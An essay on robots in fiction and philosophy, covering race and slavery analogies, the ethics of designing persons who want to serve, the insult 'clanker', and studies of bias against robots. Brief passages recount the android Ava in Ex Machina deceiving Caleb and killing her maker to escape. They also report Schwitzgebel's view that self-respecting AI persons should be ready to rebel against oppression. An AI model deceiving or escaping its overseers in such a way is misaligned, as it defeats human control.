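Near the end of *Blade Runner*, the rebel replicant Roy Batty watches Deckard dangle from a roof and tells him that to live in fear is to be a slave. Rutger Hauer, who plays Batty, is blond and blue-eyed. Cave and Dihal think film-makers cast white actors as such rebels because white audiences can't imagine Black machines surpassing them. Whatever the reason, the casting lets a white viewer pity the slave without having to identify with anyone of another race, and it leaves the people who were actually enslaved out of the story.

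Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's whole argument, claiming that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. That may be true of the software, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people picture AI. A better objection is that they count some robots as racially white because their plastic is white, which is also a common colour for refrigerators. Cave and Dihal have some support on this point from experiments in which most people assigned a race to robots coloured black or white.

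Park (2021) answers in *More than Skin Deep* that whiteness takes many forms in these portrayals and that critics need to consider it together with gender. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal accept the variety but argue that white machines, like white people, get a wide range of roles, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

Casting more Black androids wouldn't simply solve the problem. In *Robotics has a race problem*, Sparrow writes that engineers who make social robots look white invite accusations of racism, but those who make them look Black, Brown or Asian risk representing those people as slaves. Film-makers and game designers face much the same choice.

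### *Detroit: Become Human*

The video game *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), which David Cage wrote and directed, takes the second risk. It is set in Detroit in 2038, where androids do so much of the work that 30 to 40 per cent of the population is unemployed. The player controls three androids in turn: Kara, a housekeeper; Connor, who works for the police; and Markus, who is dark-skinned and comes to lead a revolt.

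Early in the game, Markus rides in the androids' compartment at the back of the bus. Kara later flees to Canada along something like the Underground Railroad, the network that helped slaves escape. Markus leads marches through the city, and when he frees androids from some shops, the player can have him smash the windows or paint slogans and symbols, including "We Have A Dream" and a Black Power fist. According to Sexton, Cage says that the game is about androids who want to be free and has denied making any such references, a denial that is very hard to believe.

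The player's choices raise or lower a score for public opinion. The score falls if Kara kills her violent owner while protecting his daughter, and rises sharply if Markus sacrifices himself to the riot police. Sexton objects that the game rewards players for letting androids come to harm. The score has some basis in history, since televised police violence did turn many white Americans against segregation. But it makes freedom depend on how well the victims suffer in front of spectators, and it barely accounts for the lawsuits and boycotts that forced segregationists to give way whether or not they felt sympathy.

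Critics also complain that Cage borrowed the history of the civil rights movement for his androids and largely left out Black people. Most of Detroit's residents are Black, and some of them would surely have had strong feelings about the return of segregated buses, but the game hardly explores this. One exception is Rose, a Black woman who shelters runaway androids and, in a few lines, connects their situation with what her own people went through.

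The best defence of the game is that playing as an android gives players a kind of understanding that watching one can't. Even Sexton, who dislikes most of the writing, thinks the game is arguably at its best when an android breaks its programming. In one scene, Kara's owner orders her to stay put and goes upstairs to hurt his daughter, Alice. The order appears as a wall of orange text. The player can't follow him until Kara breaks through the wall, and Alice dies if the player does nothing.

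The scene is good and probably teaches players something about helplessness, but it is worse at teaching them about segregation. Kara can't disobey until something changes in her, whereas Black passengers in Alabama could want a seat at the front, but the police would arrest them for taking one. The game also turns the fight with Kara's owner into a series of button prompts, which Sexton thinks distances players from the violence. Players who want to complete the game fully have to go back and try every branch, including the one where Alice dies.

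### Pain on unfeeling bodies

Sexton argues in her dissertation that robots in fiction suffer so much violence because writers keep telling us that they feel no pain, which makes the violence permissible. The cartoon *Samurai Jack* could show its hero hacking enemies to pieces because they were robots and the splashes were oil. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, C-3PO's complaints about being in pieces provide comic relief from the torture of Han Solo, a human.

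Sexton then borrows an idea from the critic Tony Vinci, who thinks the humans in Dick's novel avoid facing their own losses by displacing them onto androids. She finds this throughout robot fiction, where humans displace their trauma onto the robot's body, and the robot often forms a new sense of self from what people have done to it.

"The Second Renaissance" is her clearest example involving race. The name of the robot on trial, B1-66ER, refers to Bigger Thomas, the young Black man condemned to death in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son* (1940). In the riots after the trial, men tear the clothes off what seems to be a human woman, then tear the skin from her face, revealing a machine. Using a robot lets Maeda show how racist and sexual violence works without showing a human victim, but it also lets viewers tell themselves that nobody got hurt. The comparison also fails, as Sexton says,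 when the machines of *The Matrix* later enslave humanity. A racist viewer could take that as proof that the mob was right to be afraid.

"Transfer" here is a way of reading stories. Sexton doesn't show that an audience's trauma is transferred, and a viewer might equally leave the cinema more upset. The idea is useful because it makes us ask where the original victims have gone.

The displaced workers are still present in Park Min-gyu's short story "Roadkill" (2011), which Sexton also discusses. Robots have replaced the working class, and a corporation has shut the unemployed away behind a road with traffic so fast that nobody can cross it alive. Two robots, Maksi and Mao, clean remains off the road, believing they come from animals. One night they find a baby's body, and their human supervisor, Josah, orders them to dispose of it. When Mao resists, Josah beats him with a baseball bat. Maksi's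 highest rule is to protect human dignity, so he disobeys and carries the child until his battery runs out. The reader has met the family who died on the road, so sympathy for the robots doesn't replace sympathy for the workers. Cage could have treated his Detroiters in a similar way.

### The manufactured woman

In stories about artificial women, the design shows what the makers want. Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives* (1972), which Bryan Forbes filmed in 1975, follows Joanna Eberhart, a photographer who moves with her husband to a Connecticut suburb where the other wives care about little except housework. She comes to believe that the local Men's Association is killing wives and replacing them with robots. In the film, she asks the ringleader why, and he answers that the men do it because they can.

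The men of Stepford kill their wives and replace them with robots that have the women's looks, with enhanced figures, but not their work, friendships or opinions. The victims are the dead women. Neither Levin's novel nor Forbes's film gives any reason to think the robots mind being robots, so it would be a mistake to read every artificial servant as an oppressed person. At the end of the novel, Levin hints that the next victim will be Ruthanne Hendry, whose family is the first Black family in town.

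In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), the product has a mind. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to judge whether Ava, an android he keeps locked up, is conscious. Caleb falls for her, then learns that Nathan designed her face using Caleb's pornography searches. He also finds earlier female models hanging in cupboards. Ava persuades him to help her escape, kills Nathan with the help of another android, Kyoko, and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

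Arruda (2020), in *Uncanny Valleys*, argues that the makers in such stories assume they can control the women they build and have a right to do so. Nathan also needs Ava to want things, to prove that he has made a mind, but he needs her to stay in her room. The customers in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Heart Goes Last* (2015), which Arruda also discusses, want something similar. Sceptics complain that the new sex robots can't feel pain, and supporters reply that the company is trying to change this. Arruda concludes that a mere object would disappoint these men because they want to turn a person into an object. The company's next product is brain surgery that makes a real woman desire only the client.

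Caleb is much nicer than Nathan, but he also expects Ava to want him in return for rescuing her. She never promises him that, but abandoning him is still a terrible thing to do.

*Ex Machina* also supports Park's point about race and gender. Kyoko, played by an actress of Japanese descent, cooks, serves, has sex with Nathan and never speaks. Ava escapes by covering her machinery with skin from the earlier models and putting on a white dress, so that she looks like a well-off white woman. Sexton quotes Kakoudaki, who describes this as an appropriation of other identities and notes that Ava doesn't help any of the other women escape.

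### Was it ever an open question?

The most serious problem with the slavery analogy is that a robot's personhood is open to doubt in a way that an enslaved human being's never was. Data's hearing is exciting because a reasonable judge could rule either way. A viewer who takes it as a picture of slavery may conclude that slaveholders faced a hard question and got it wrong.

In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to argue that the slave was a man because slaveholders had already admitted it. They punished slaves for crimes, which made sense only if slaves were responsible for their actions, and they passed laws against teaching slaves to read. Douglass said he would argue the point when someone could show him similar laws about farm animals.

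Defenders of the analogy can reply that these stories examine how oppressors reason, not what their victims are like. *Sex Robot Matters* (2016), an article about slavery and the rights of machines, describes slavery as recasting a person as property for more powerful people to buy, sell and use. Fiction can show this recasting in progress. Dick's advertisement, for example, shows how someone might sell a servant to people who would rather not think about it, even though it reveals nothing about what Black people are like.

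The reply works well when the audience knows that the android is a person and the characters have a motive for not knowing. Joe in *Humans* doesn't look closely at Anita because, if he saw that she was a person, he would have to stop using her. His ignorance is much more like the slaveholders' than an honest judge's uncertainty is.

But writers often make the oppressor's claims true of robots. Defenders of slavery falsely said that Black people were made for labour, felt less pain than whites and would massacre their masters if freed. Fictional robots, though, are made for labour, may feel no pain and fairly often massacre people. The writer can then dispute only whether these claims justify owning the robot. Dick's replica of Lincoln makes a good case that they don't, with its argument about earned bread. A reader could accept that argument and still believe the slaveholders' other claims,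 as many white opponents of slavery did.

The analogy is weaker still as an argument for the rights of machines. Putnam's comparison of hardware with skin colour and Levy's later case for marrying robots, which Chude-Sokei examines, both have this weakness. Levy treats interracial marriage as the precedent, since people once banned it because they believed races were different biological kinds. That history is a good reason to distrust our first reactions to an unfamiliar kind of being. But both people in the couples who broke the ban wanted to marry, and Levy would still have to show that the robot wants anything.

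## Is it wrong to make a person who wants to serve?

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large dairy animal walks up to a table of diners, introduces itself as the main Dish of the Day and recommends parts of its own body. Arthur Dent, a human, is horrified and asks for a green salad. His companion Zaphod says that eating an animal that wants to be eaten is better than eating one that doesn't. Arthur can't answer this and decides not to think about it. Zaphod orders four rare steaks, and the animal goes off to shoot itself.

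It is hard to say what Arthur should have replied. Most of the mistreated androids in fiction want something that people deny them. Data refuses to let Maddox take him apart, and Andrew asks for his freedom. But suppose a manufacturer makes a person who loves doing laundry and is delighted to find more every morning. Nobody frustrates her desires or forces her to do anything, so if making her is wrong, the reason can't be the one usually given for why slavery is wrong.

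### Petersen's laundry lover

The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that it is wrong to make a person who wants to serve. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends building and employing non-human persons designed to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. He imagines a robot that enjoys the look and smell of clean laundry as much as humans enjoy an orgasm. This preference is arbitrary, but he thinks the human taste for tea is just as arbitrary.

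In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order out of metal or living cells. One button makes an ordinary baby, which anyone who accepts IVF will find hard to object to. Another makes a child who is immune to tobacco's appeal and loves mathematics, traits that many parents already try to bring about. Later buttons make someone who longs to cure cancer, someone who most enjoys making other people happy, and someone who loves laundry. A critic of making people who want to serve has to say which button is the first wrong one to press, and why.

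Petersen rejects the objection that a person with designed desires isn't free. He argues that evolution might one day produce humans born with a passion for mathematics or for helping others, and that nobody would call them unfree. His imaginary Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of such a person today. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, freedom depends on a person's origin even when everything else is the same. It would also follow that if God designed humans, none of us has ever had a purpose of our own.

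Petersen's conclusion depends on six claims:

1. A manufactured being can be a person. Otherwise the laundry lover is only an elaborate washing machine.
2. A desire that a designer installed can be as much the being's own as one that evolution installed.
3. The being has its desires from the start, so nobody has overwritten the wishes of an earlier person.
4. The work is morally permissible and safe for the being, and its life is worth living.
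5. Nobody owns the being, and it can reconsider its desires and leave.
6. Adding a worthwhile life to the world isn't wrong just because a better one was possible.

These conditions are demanding. The family that commissions the laundry lover has no more right to own her than parents have to own a baby because they paid the obstetrician. If people stopped wearing clothes, we would have to dirty some for her to wash. Petersen opposes designing people to crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and he says in a note that creating Adams's cow is probably impermissible. In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen (2016) extends the argument to sex robots and suggests that being designed for sex may be very good for the robot. His conditions would still rule out what happens to Mia in *Humans*, because her captors put their software over a personality she already had.

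Many people will feel that a life spent doing laundry is a poor one, even if it is happy. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Petersen replies that, by Mill's own test, the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both, and someone made to love laundry might watch Shakespeare and still prefer laundry.

Even if she is a satisfied fool, it is hard to say whom her maker has harmed. If the maker had pressed the button for a sculptor, a different person would have existed, so the laundry lover can't complain that she missed a sculptor's life. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen admits that the reasoning has strange results, such as implying that the miller's daughter harmed nobody by promising her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, because without the promise she would never have married the king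 and had that child.

He therefore allows that it may be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, since the sculptor's life would be better. But one can press both buttons and make both. If it were wrong to add a good life that isn't the best possible, he argues, the world would get slightly worse every time a dolphin was born. He concedes that his position is the most controversial step toward what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

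Petersen most often hears the objection that if we may design robots to love drudgery, we may do the same to humans, like the Delta caste bred for menial work in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen also dislikes the idea of the Deltas, but he can't find an ethical theory that explains why making them is wrong and also applies to robots. An Aristotelian could say that humans have a natural way to flourish and that engineering them away from it harms them, but a robot has no natural way of life to lose. Petersen made this reply harder to use in 2011 by arguing that servants made of metal and of human-like flesh are morally equivalent. On that view, a reader who can't accept growing a woman in a vat to love doing other people's laundry should probably not accept building the robot either.

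### Walker's nanny

Mark Walker takes the opposite view in his 2006 paper *Mary Poppins 3000s of the World Unite*. He imagines a robot nanny, the MP3000, that is satisfied only when looking after your children, Jack and Jill. It hurries from the assembly line to your house and begs to care for them. Walker's subtitle mentions a moral paradox, and one apparent paradox is that a good nanny needs much of a person's intelligence and feeling, but the more it has of them, the harder it is to justify making it just to be your nanny.

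Walker says that a manufacturer who builds an artificial nanny to want to look after children has made a "happy slave" and robbed it of the ability to choose its own life plan. Petersen replies that a nanny with a strong desire to look after children is as free as a sculptor with an equally strong desire to sculpt. Kant forbids using a person merely as a means, but people use each other as means all the time while respecting each other's ends. If the nanny wants to look after your children, letting it do so respects its ends as well as yours.

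The nanny isn't robbed of another life plan, since it never had one. But Petersen worries too little about whether it could get one. He says that a robot could reason its way out of its desires, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, and that we would then have to let it go. He also says that a competent designer would make this very unlikely, and a right to leave is worth little if the maker has ensured that hardly anyone will want to use it. Gandhi had reasons to fast because he cared about things other than eating. A nanny that cares only about Jack and Jill has no other desire that could outweigh that one, and it will be in trouble when they grow up.

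In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) develops this point using the philosopher Alfred Mele's idea of desires that a person is practically unable to shed. Humans arguably have a few of these, such as the desires for food and warmth, but we can drop many others and acquire new ones throughout our lives. Bales is discussing a "mere servant", whose desires all relate to its service. On Mele's account, its makers have compelled it to have those desires. Bales accepts that this objection might not apply to a servant with a wider range of interests, many of which it could give up.

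### Self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think Adams's cow lacks self-respect. It has a mind as good as the diners' and matters as much as they do, yet it treats its life as less important than their dinner. They blame its makers for this and propose that anyone who makes a being with human moral status should design it to appreciate its own value. Their objection doesn't depend on whether the cow could have had a happier life in a meadow, because parents have no duty to have the happiest possible children either.

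Schwitzgebel and Garza also describe Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile and who agrees with whatever political views his owner holds. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must have the same preferences. If the owner dies, Jeeves must reorganise all his desires, whereas if Jeeves died, the owner would only have to mourn him. Petersen could say that he defends servitude, not self-destruction. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that servants have tended to die early, and that in an emergency the master will own the life vest.

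This objection works much better against Jeeves than against the laundry lover. Jeeves wants whatever his owner wants, while she wants clean laundry and would still want it if everyone else lost interest. Humans can love such work without being servile. *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) mentions Cam, who graduated from a university in the 1980s, has cleaned up in its cafeteria ever since, and enjoys it. Schwitzgebel thinks an employee like this can make a self-interested choice and need not treat his own interests as secondary.

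Schwitzgebel is harsher about Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Klara is an "Artificial Friend" designed to devote herself to a disabled girl named Josie, and she ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. He calls her creation a beautiful, pleasant atrocity, because she can't value herself as Josie's equal. He argues that it would be odd to respect every person except yourself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and realised that one of them was you, you wouldn't decide that this passenger alone deserved no respect.

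The mirror shows that Klara is mistaken if she thinks she matters less than Josie. But she might think they matter equally and still care more about Josie, as many parents care more about their children than about themselves. Sacrifice is better evidence of low self-respect when the benefit is trivial, as in the cow's case. Schwitzgebel admits that he can't persuade classical utilitarians, who will see a great deal of pleasure and very little suffering in a world of happy servants. He also accepts that artificial persons with proper self-respect can't be perfectly safe for humans, since they should be ready to rebel if we oppress them badly enough.

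### The two probes

Schwitzgebel and Garza's most difficult case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wakes and immediately sets off on a three-day dive into the Sun. It revises its scientific theories on the way down, adjusts its instruments to match, and dies in ecstasy as it sends back its last findings. It knows its makers gave it these values and is glad they did. The probe isn't subordinate to anyone in particular, and a scientist might freely give her life for such a mission. If its makers had designed it to die testing the temperature of a can of soda, Schwitzgebel and Garza would say it plainly lacked self-respect.

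They compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which has robot parents, goes to robot school and eventually chooses to study the Sun. By the time Second Probe makes the same dive for the same reasons, it may be identical to Sun Probe except for its memories. They think Second Probe chooses more freely because it has had time to consider other values. They call a human-like ability to reflect on one's values, without the opportunity to use it, "a teasing half-gift", and argue that makers should give any being with that ability a real chance to explore alternatives and perhaps change its mind.

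Petersen's argument about duplicates doesn't count against this, because it says that origins don't matter if two beings are otherwise the same, and the probes have different memories. Second Probe knows what some other lives would be like and has rejected them, whereas Sun Probe has never tried anything else. Petersen's argument does support the claim that an inborn desire can be one's own whether it came from evolution or from a factory, but in either case its owner may still need time to decide whether to keep it.

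A maker could meet this demand in name only, by giving the beings a long childhood but also a temperament that leads every one of them to choose the trip to the Sun or the laundry. The opportunity is real only if some of them might choose something else. Petersen agrees that servants may leave, so his remaining disagreement with Schwitzgebel and Garza is mostly about how far a maker may go to ensure that servants never want to leave. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that beings with this freedom would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to make any.

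### Contempt for a contented servant

Bales also objects to the maker's attitude. He thinks whether someone is autonomous depends partly on her relations with other people. A maker who shapes someone's whole will to serve his own wishes treats her as a tool, which is disrespectful even if she loves the result.

This gives Bales a good answer to the argument about duplicates, because a manufacturer can disrespect someone and evolution can't. Two people may have identical scars, one from a fall and one from an assault, but only the second has an attacker to blame. Similarly, an evolved laundry lover and her manufactured duplicate could have exactly the same desires, but only the duplicate could have a complaint about how she got them. Bartek Chomanski finds a related fault in the maker's character, which he calls the vice of manipulativeness. Even so, *Should the State Prohibit the Production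 of Artificial…* argues that the wrongness of making such servants isn't enough reason to make it a crime.

Petersen can ask how an act wrongs someone if it leaves her no worse off. Bales replies with the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. This can be wrong even if she ends up no worse off. The example is a fair counterexample to the principle that an act wrongs someone only if it leaves her worse off, but it differs from the case of the laundry lover, who hadn't made a choice that someone else could override.

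Gregory Kavka's example, which Bales also uses, is a closer comparison. A couple have a child only because they plan to sell it into slavery. The child's life will still be worth living, and the child would otherwise never have existed. Kavka and Bales both condemn the couple, and most people would agree.

This child will presumably hate being a slave, so the case still doesn't show that it is wrong to create a contented one. Suppose, then, that the couple can take a pill that guarantees the child will love slavery. Most people will think the pill makes the plan more sinister, although it makes the child happier. Petersen could say that his laundry lover, unlike this child, has no owner. That difference is important, but it means that his defence depends at least as much on her freedom to leave as on her happiness.

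The charge of contempt doesn't apply to every maker. Somebody might create a person who loves doing laundry partly because she would have a good life and partly for the clean shirts, and give her other interests too. Parents often have mixed motives for having children. But a customer who insists that she never want anything else is much harder to defend.

### Retrievers, children and the deferential wife

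Petersen's best comparison is with dogs. Breeders designed Labradors to fetch for hunters, but the desire to fetch is plainly the dog's own. It would be kinder to throw a stick for a Labrador than to stop it from fetching. Petersen imagines making the dog as intelligent as a person without changing its desires, and he doesn't see why fetching would then become wrong.

Labradors show that a designed desire can be genuine and that satisfying it can be good for the animal. But, as Bales says, they have plenty of desires that don't depend on ours, and they often want to keep fetching long after their owners want to stop. A retriever with a person's intelligence could also wonder why it loved sticks so much and what else it might do, and its breeder would then owe it more than the chance to fetch.

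Petersen's comparison with parents gives him less support. Parents work hard to give their children a taste for music or vegetables, and he finds it odd to praise this and condemn someone who achieves the same thing by design. He is right that shaping a person's desires isn't wrong in itself. But parents usually do it for the child's sake, and they often fail. We would think badly of a couple who raised their daughter to love laundry so that she would always do theirs, and worse of them if they had a method that couldn't fail. If makers have special duties like those parents have, as Schwitzgebel and Garza argued in their earlier paper, they owe more to the people they make than Petersen's conditions require.

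People living under oppression sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Bales discusses a related example, the philosopher Thomas Hill's case of a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She may be perfectly content, but few people would take this as proof that her husband treats her fairly.

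One reason to distrust a servile human's contentment is that she might have wanted more if she had grown up in a fairer society. This doesn't apply to the laundry lover, who never had any other desires for her society to suppress. Bales thinks this makes her position worse, since even the most servile human has some independent desires. That view is plausible for Robo-Jeeves, but much less so for a laundry lover who also likes Mahler and plays cards with her friends.

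Another reason is that the husband benefits from his wife's contentment and can use it to excuse himself. The same is true of anyone who orders a servant from the Person-o-Matic, and he has also paid for the contentment. Petersen recognises the danger. He points out that intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for slavery, and says that if the controversy persists we should err on the safe side, with a wide margin for error. People who only want their laundry done could avoid the problem by building servants that aren't persons, as Joanna Bryson advises in *Robots Should Be Slaves*.

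## Is hostility to robots a form of prejudice?

Stories often make hostility to robots look like prejudice by modelling it on racism. Whether hostility to real or possible robots is prejudice depends on how prejudice is defined. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport defined ethnic prejudice as an antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalisation. On that definition, a prejudiced person dislikes someone for belonging to a group, and the judgement behind the dislike is unfair because it goes beyond the evidence and doesn't change when new evidence appears.

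Suppose a delivery robot blocks the pavement and forces a man in a wheelchair into the road. He isn't prejudiced if he resents that robot or the company that sent it. If he decides that all robots are a menace, he is generalising from one case, but he may change his mind when another robot gives way to him. He starts to look prejudiced if he hates the second robot just as much.

We also expect prejudice to have a victim, though it doesn't need one. Someone could hold bigoted opinions about Martians, but if Martians don't exist, those opinions do them no injustice. Hostility to robots could likewise be faulty thinking without wronging robots, and it might still wrong people.

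The psychologists Eric Vanman and Arvid Kappas argued in 2019 that people will come to see robots as an out-group, a "them" as opposed to "us". They expect discrimination to follow, and they worry about how much sentient robots would suffer from it. They are probably right about the out-group, but seeing a group as "them", as most householders see burglars, isn't always unfair.

### "Clanker"

The writer William Tenn used "clanker" for film robots in 1958, but the modern insult comes from *Star Wars*, where it is aimed at battle droids. It appeared in the video game *Republic Commando* in 2005, and most people first heard it in a 2008 episode of the animated series *The Clone Wars*, according to Rolling Stone India. Fans kept using it online, and in July 2025 it spread on TikTok and Instagram. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a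 popular video in which a couple drive past a delivery robot stuck on some grass and shout "Clanker!" at it. Around the same time, Senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let callers speak to a human being. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) declared "clanker" the winning word of the summer.

By then people were applying "clanker" to chatbots and automated phone lines as well as robots, and even to humans who defended them. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Dellinger (2026) reported the news in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*. The ban covers only extreme and repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and it exempts ordinary frustration, so calling Claude a clanker once would presumably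 not break it.

The linguist Adam Aleksic finds the word ironic because speakers have to raise a robot to the level of a human before they can dehumanise it, and so they give it more personality than it has. He said this to NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public. Vesti.bg's *От „Междузвездни войни“ до реалността* reports a similar remark he made to HuffPost, that a slur of the kind people use on each other both personifies and dehumanises AI. Someone who calls a printer a useless heap of junk is only complaining about it, but a slur puts its target in a despised class of people, so the couple in the car have to pretend for a moment that the delivery robot belongs to one.

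They needn't believe it, though. People also post videos apologising to their future robot overlords for having said "the c-word", and few of them can be seriously worried. Someone who uses the word is closely imitating prejudice, but we can't tell from that what they think of robots.

Linguists disagree about whether "clanker" is a slur. Aleksic is sure it is. The news site Axios, drawing on the work of the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, argued that it is merely derogatory because it doesn't perpetuate any social inequality. Nicole Holliday, a linguist quoted in Fritinancy's *Word of the week*, says slurs usually come from a powerful majority and target a minority. She thinks people tolerate "clanker" because they see humans as the weaker side, and "punching up is always more socially acceptable than punching down."

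That is a fair description of a caller stuck in a phone menu or an illustrator who has lost work to an image generator. But it is a company that has power over them, and the delivery robot on the grass has no power over anyone. Much of the hostility is a complaint, perhaps a reasonable one, about employers and technology firms, and people direct it at robots because they are easier targets.

### Jokes with human victims

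Some of the jokes raise a more serious worry, that insults for robots are being adapted from insults for people. Best of SNO's *Clanker stems from growing fatigue with AI technology* describes a sketch set in 2050, in which a woman plays a waitress who belittles a robot customer. Her accent and the restaurant suggest the American South of the 1950s, and she calls robots "wirebacks". Best of SNO derives the word from "silverback", once an insult for Black people, while Fritinancy derives it from "wetback", a slur for Mexican labourers.

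Student Life's *Clanker* (2025) argues that the trend lets people re-enact racism without consequences. Dazed asks whether anyone can make a good case for human superiority with recycled racist, homophobic and ableist language. A viewer whose grandparents were turned away by waitresses like the one in the joke can take offence, even though the robot customer can't. The joke works only if viewers recognise the routine, and some of them may enjoy hearing it again.

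Not every sketch deserves this criticism. In one with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He asks about the robot's intentions while coughing "clanker" into his fist. The joke is at least as much on the father as on the robot, and a comedian may reasonably use a bigot's lines to make fun of bigots. The waitress sketch could be satire too, but it does less to make the waitress look foolish. Somebody who mutters "clanker" at a recorded voice isn't using a racist script.

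Jessica Barfield suggested in 2023 that discrimination against a robot might also distress people who witness it, even if the robot notices nothing. These jokes can therefore harm people, though we can't be sure that they harm robots.

### Black robots and white robots

Racial prejudice may also affect reactions to robots more directly. *Robots and Racism* (2018), by Christoph Bartneck, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and others, adapted a test of "shooter bias". In the original test, participants see pictures of Black and white men, some of them armed, and must quickly decide whether to shoot. They tend to be quicker to shoot an armed man if he is Black, and slower to decide against shooting an unarmed one. The new version added pictures of a humanoid robot coloured to match the men's skin. Reaction times showed a similar bias against the black robots, and participants largely agreed on each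 robot's race.

The finding proved fragile in a 2019 follow-up by Bartneck, Arifah Addison and Kumar Yogeeswaran. They found no sign that the bias came from social priming, in this case thoughts of human race carried over from other parts of the test. But the bias disappeared when they added a brown robot, so a robot's colour may matter only when the test offers a choice between black and white. Even if the original effect is real, it is a prejudice about human race that extends to some robots, and white robots would not face it.

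### Six studies of perfect robots

Prejudice against robots as such is hard to detect because today's robots lack many human abilities, so a low opinion of them may simply be correct. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by asking people about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans. In several of the studies, participants saw a photograph of a real person, and the researchers told some of them that it showed a robot.

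| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | A human, a perfect robot and one of today's robots | Comfort, out of 10: 7.0, 5.7 and 4.3 |
| 2 | 301 | The same three, working in a pharmacy | Consciousness and soul, out of 10: 8.6, 1.7 and 0.9 |
| 3 | 201 | A human and a perfect robot, working in a shop | Rating of the service, out of 10: 6.8 and 5.3 |
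| 4 | 200 | Videos arguing that robots could, or could not, have minds | Comfort with a robot in a shop, out of 10: 5.1 and 3.9 |
| 5 | 610 | A human, a perfect robot, and a "human" later revealed to be a robot | Rating of the service, out of 10: 6.4, 5.7 and 5.5 |
| 6 | 519 | A perfect robot described plainly, as wearing out with age, or as dying from hazardous work | Moral concern, out of 100: 51.1, 49.5 and 35.3 |

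De Freitas and colleagues think people deny robots a mind because robots aren't biological. In Study 3, participants who saw the shop assistant as less of a living organism also thought she had less consciousness, soul, empathy and ability to experience meaning, and those who thought she had less of these rated the service lower. This fits the theory, but the researchers measured these opinions in a single survey, so they can't be sure which caused which.

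Two days before the main survey in Study 5, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Humans should always have the right to use robots however they want to". The 65 per cent who scored higher on this scale rated the perfect robot 1.27 points lower than the human. Among the rest, there was no significant difference. So coolness towards robots depends on the rater's attitudes as well as on the robot. However, even participants with low scores reacted coolly when they rated a "human" and then learned that it was a robot, and they may have resented the trick.

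In Study 6, all participants watched a video of a supposed robot introducing itself and read that such robots were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts eventually fail with age, and a third read that the robots work in places like radioactive mines, where the radiation kills them early. Participants then rated the robot's capacity to understand harm to itself and how far they agreed that it would be wrong to harm it, exploit it, override its will or let it die needlessly.

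Concern was about 16 points lower for the mining robots than for the robots in the plain description. Participants also rated the mining robots' capacity to understand harm at 40.1, compared with 47.2 for the robots in the plain description. Robots that wear out with age were rated 48.6, so the mention of death can't explain the drop. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they accept something that conflicts with their values. People can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the victim doesn't understand what is happening. In an earlier experiment on meat, people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when the researchers called them food animals.

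The lower estimate of the robots' minds explains only part of the lower concern, about 4 of the 16 points in the researchers' analysis. Some participants may have thought that the mining robots fully understood harm but that it was better to lose a robot than a human miner. That view might be unjust to the robots, but it doesn't deny that they have minds.

### Accurate or biased?

Anyone who has little concern for a delivery robot can reply that it deserves little. If it feels nothing, ignoring its welfare is no more prejudiced than ignoring a trolley's. De Freitas and colleagues accept that people may judge today's robots reasonably, so they used imaginary ones.

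The reply has some force even when applied to the imaginary robots. The descriptions stressed that these robots look and move like humans, do everything humans do and pass as human in long conversations, but none of this shows that they are conscious. Someone who believes, like Paul Ziff, that only living things can be conscious will deny that the pharmacy robot is conscious, for a reason that philosophers take seriously. The question about souls makes the result even harder to interpret, since many people think that only God can provide a soul. Participants in Study 6 were told that the robots were mentally indistinguishable from humans, but the evidence they were given was that people who had met one couldn't tell the difference.

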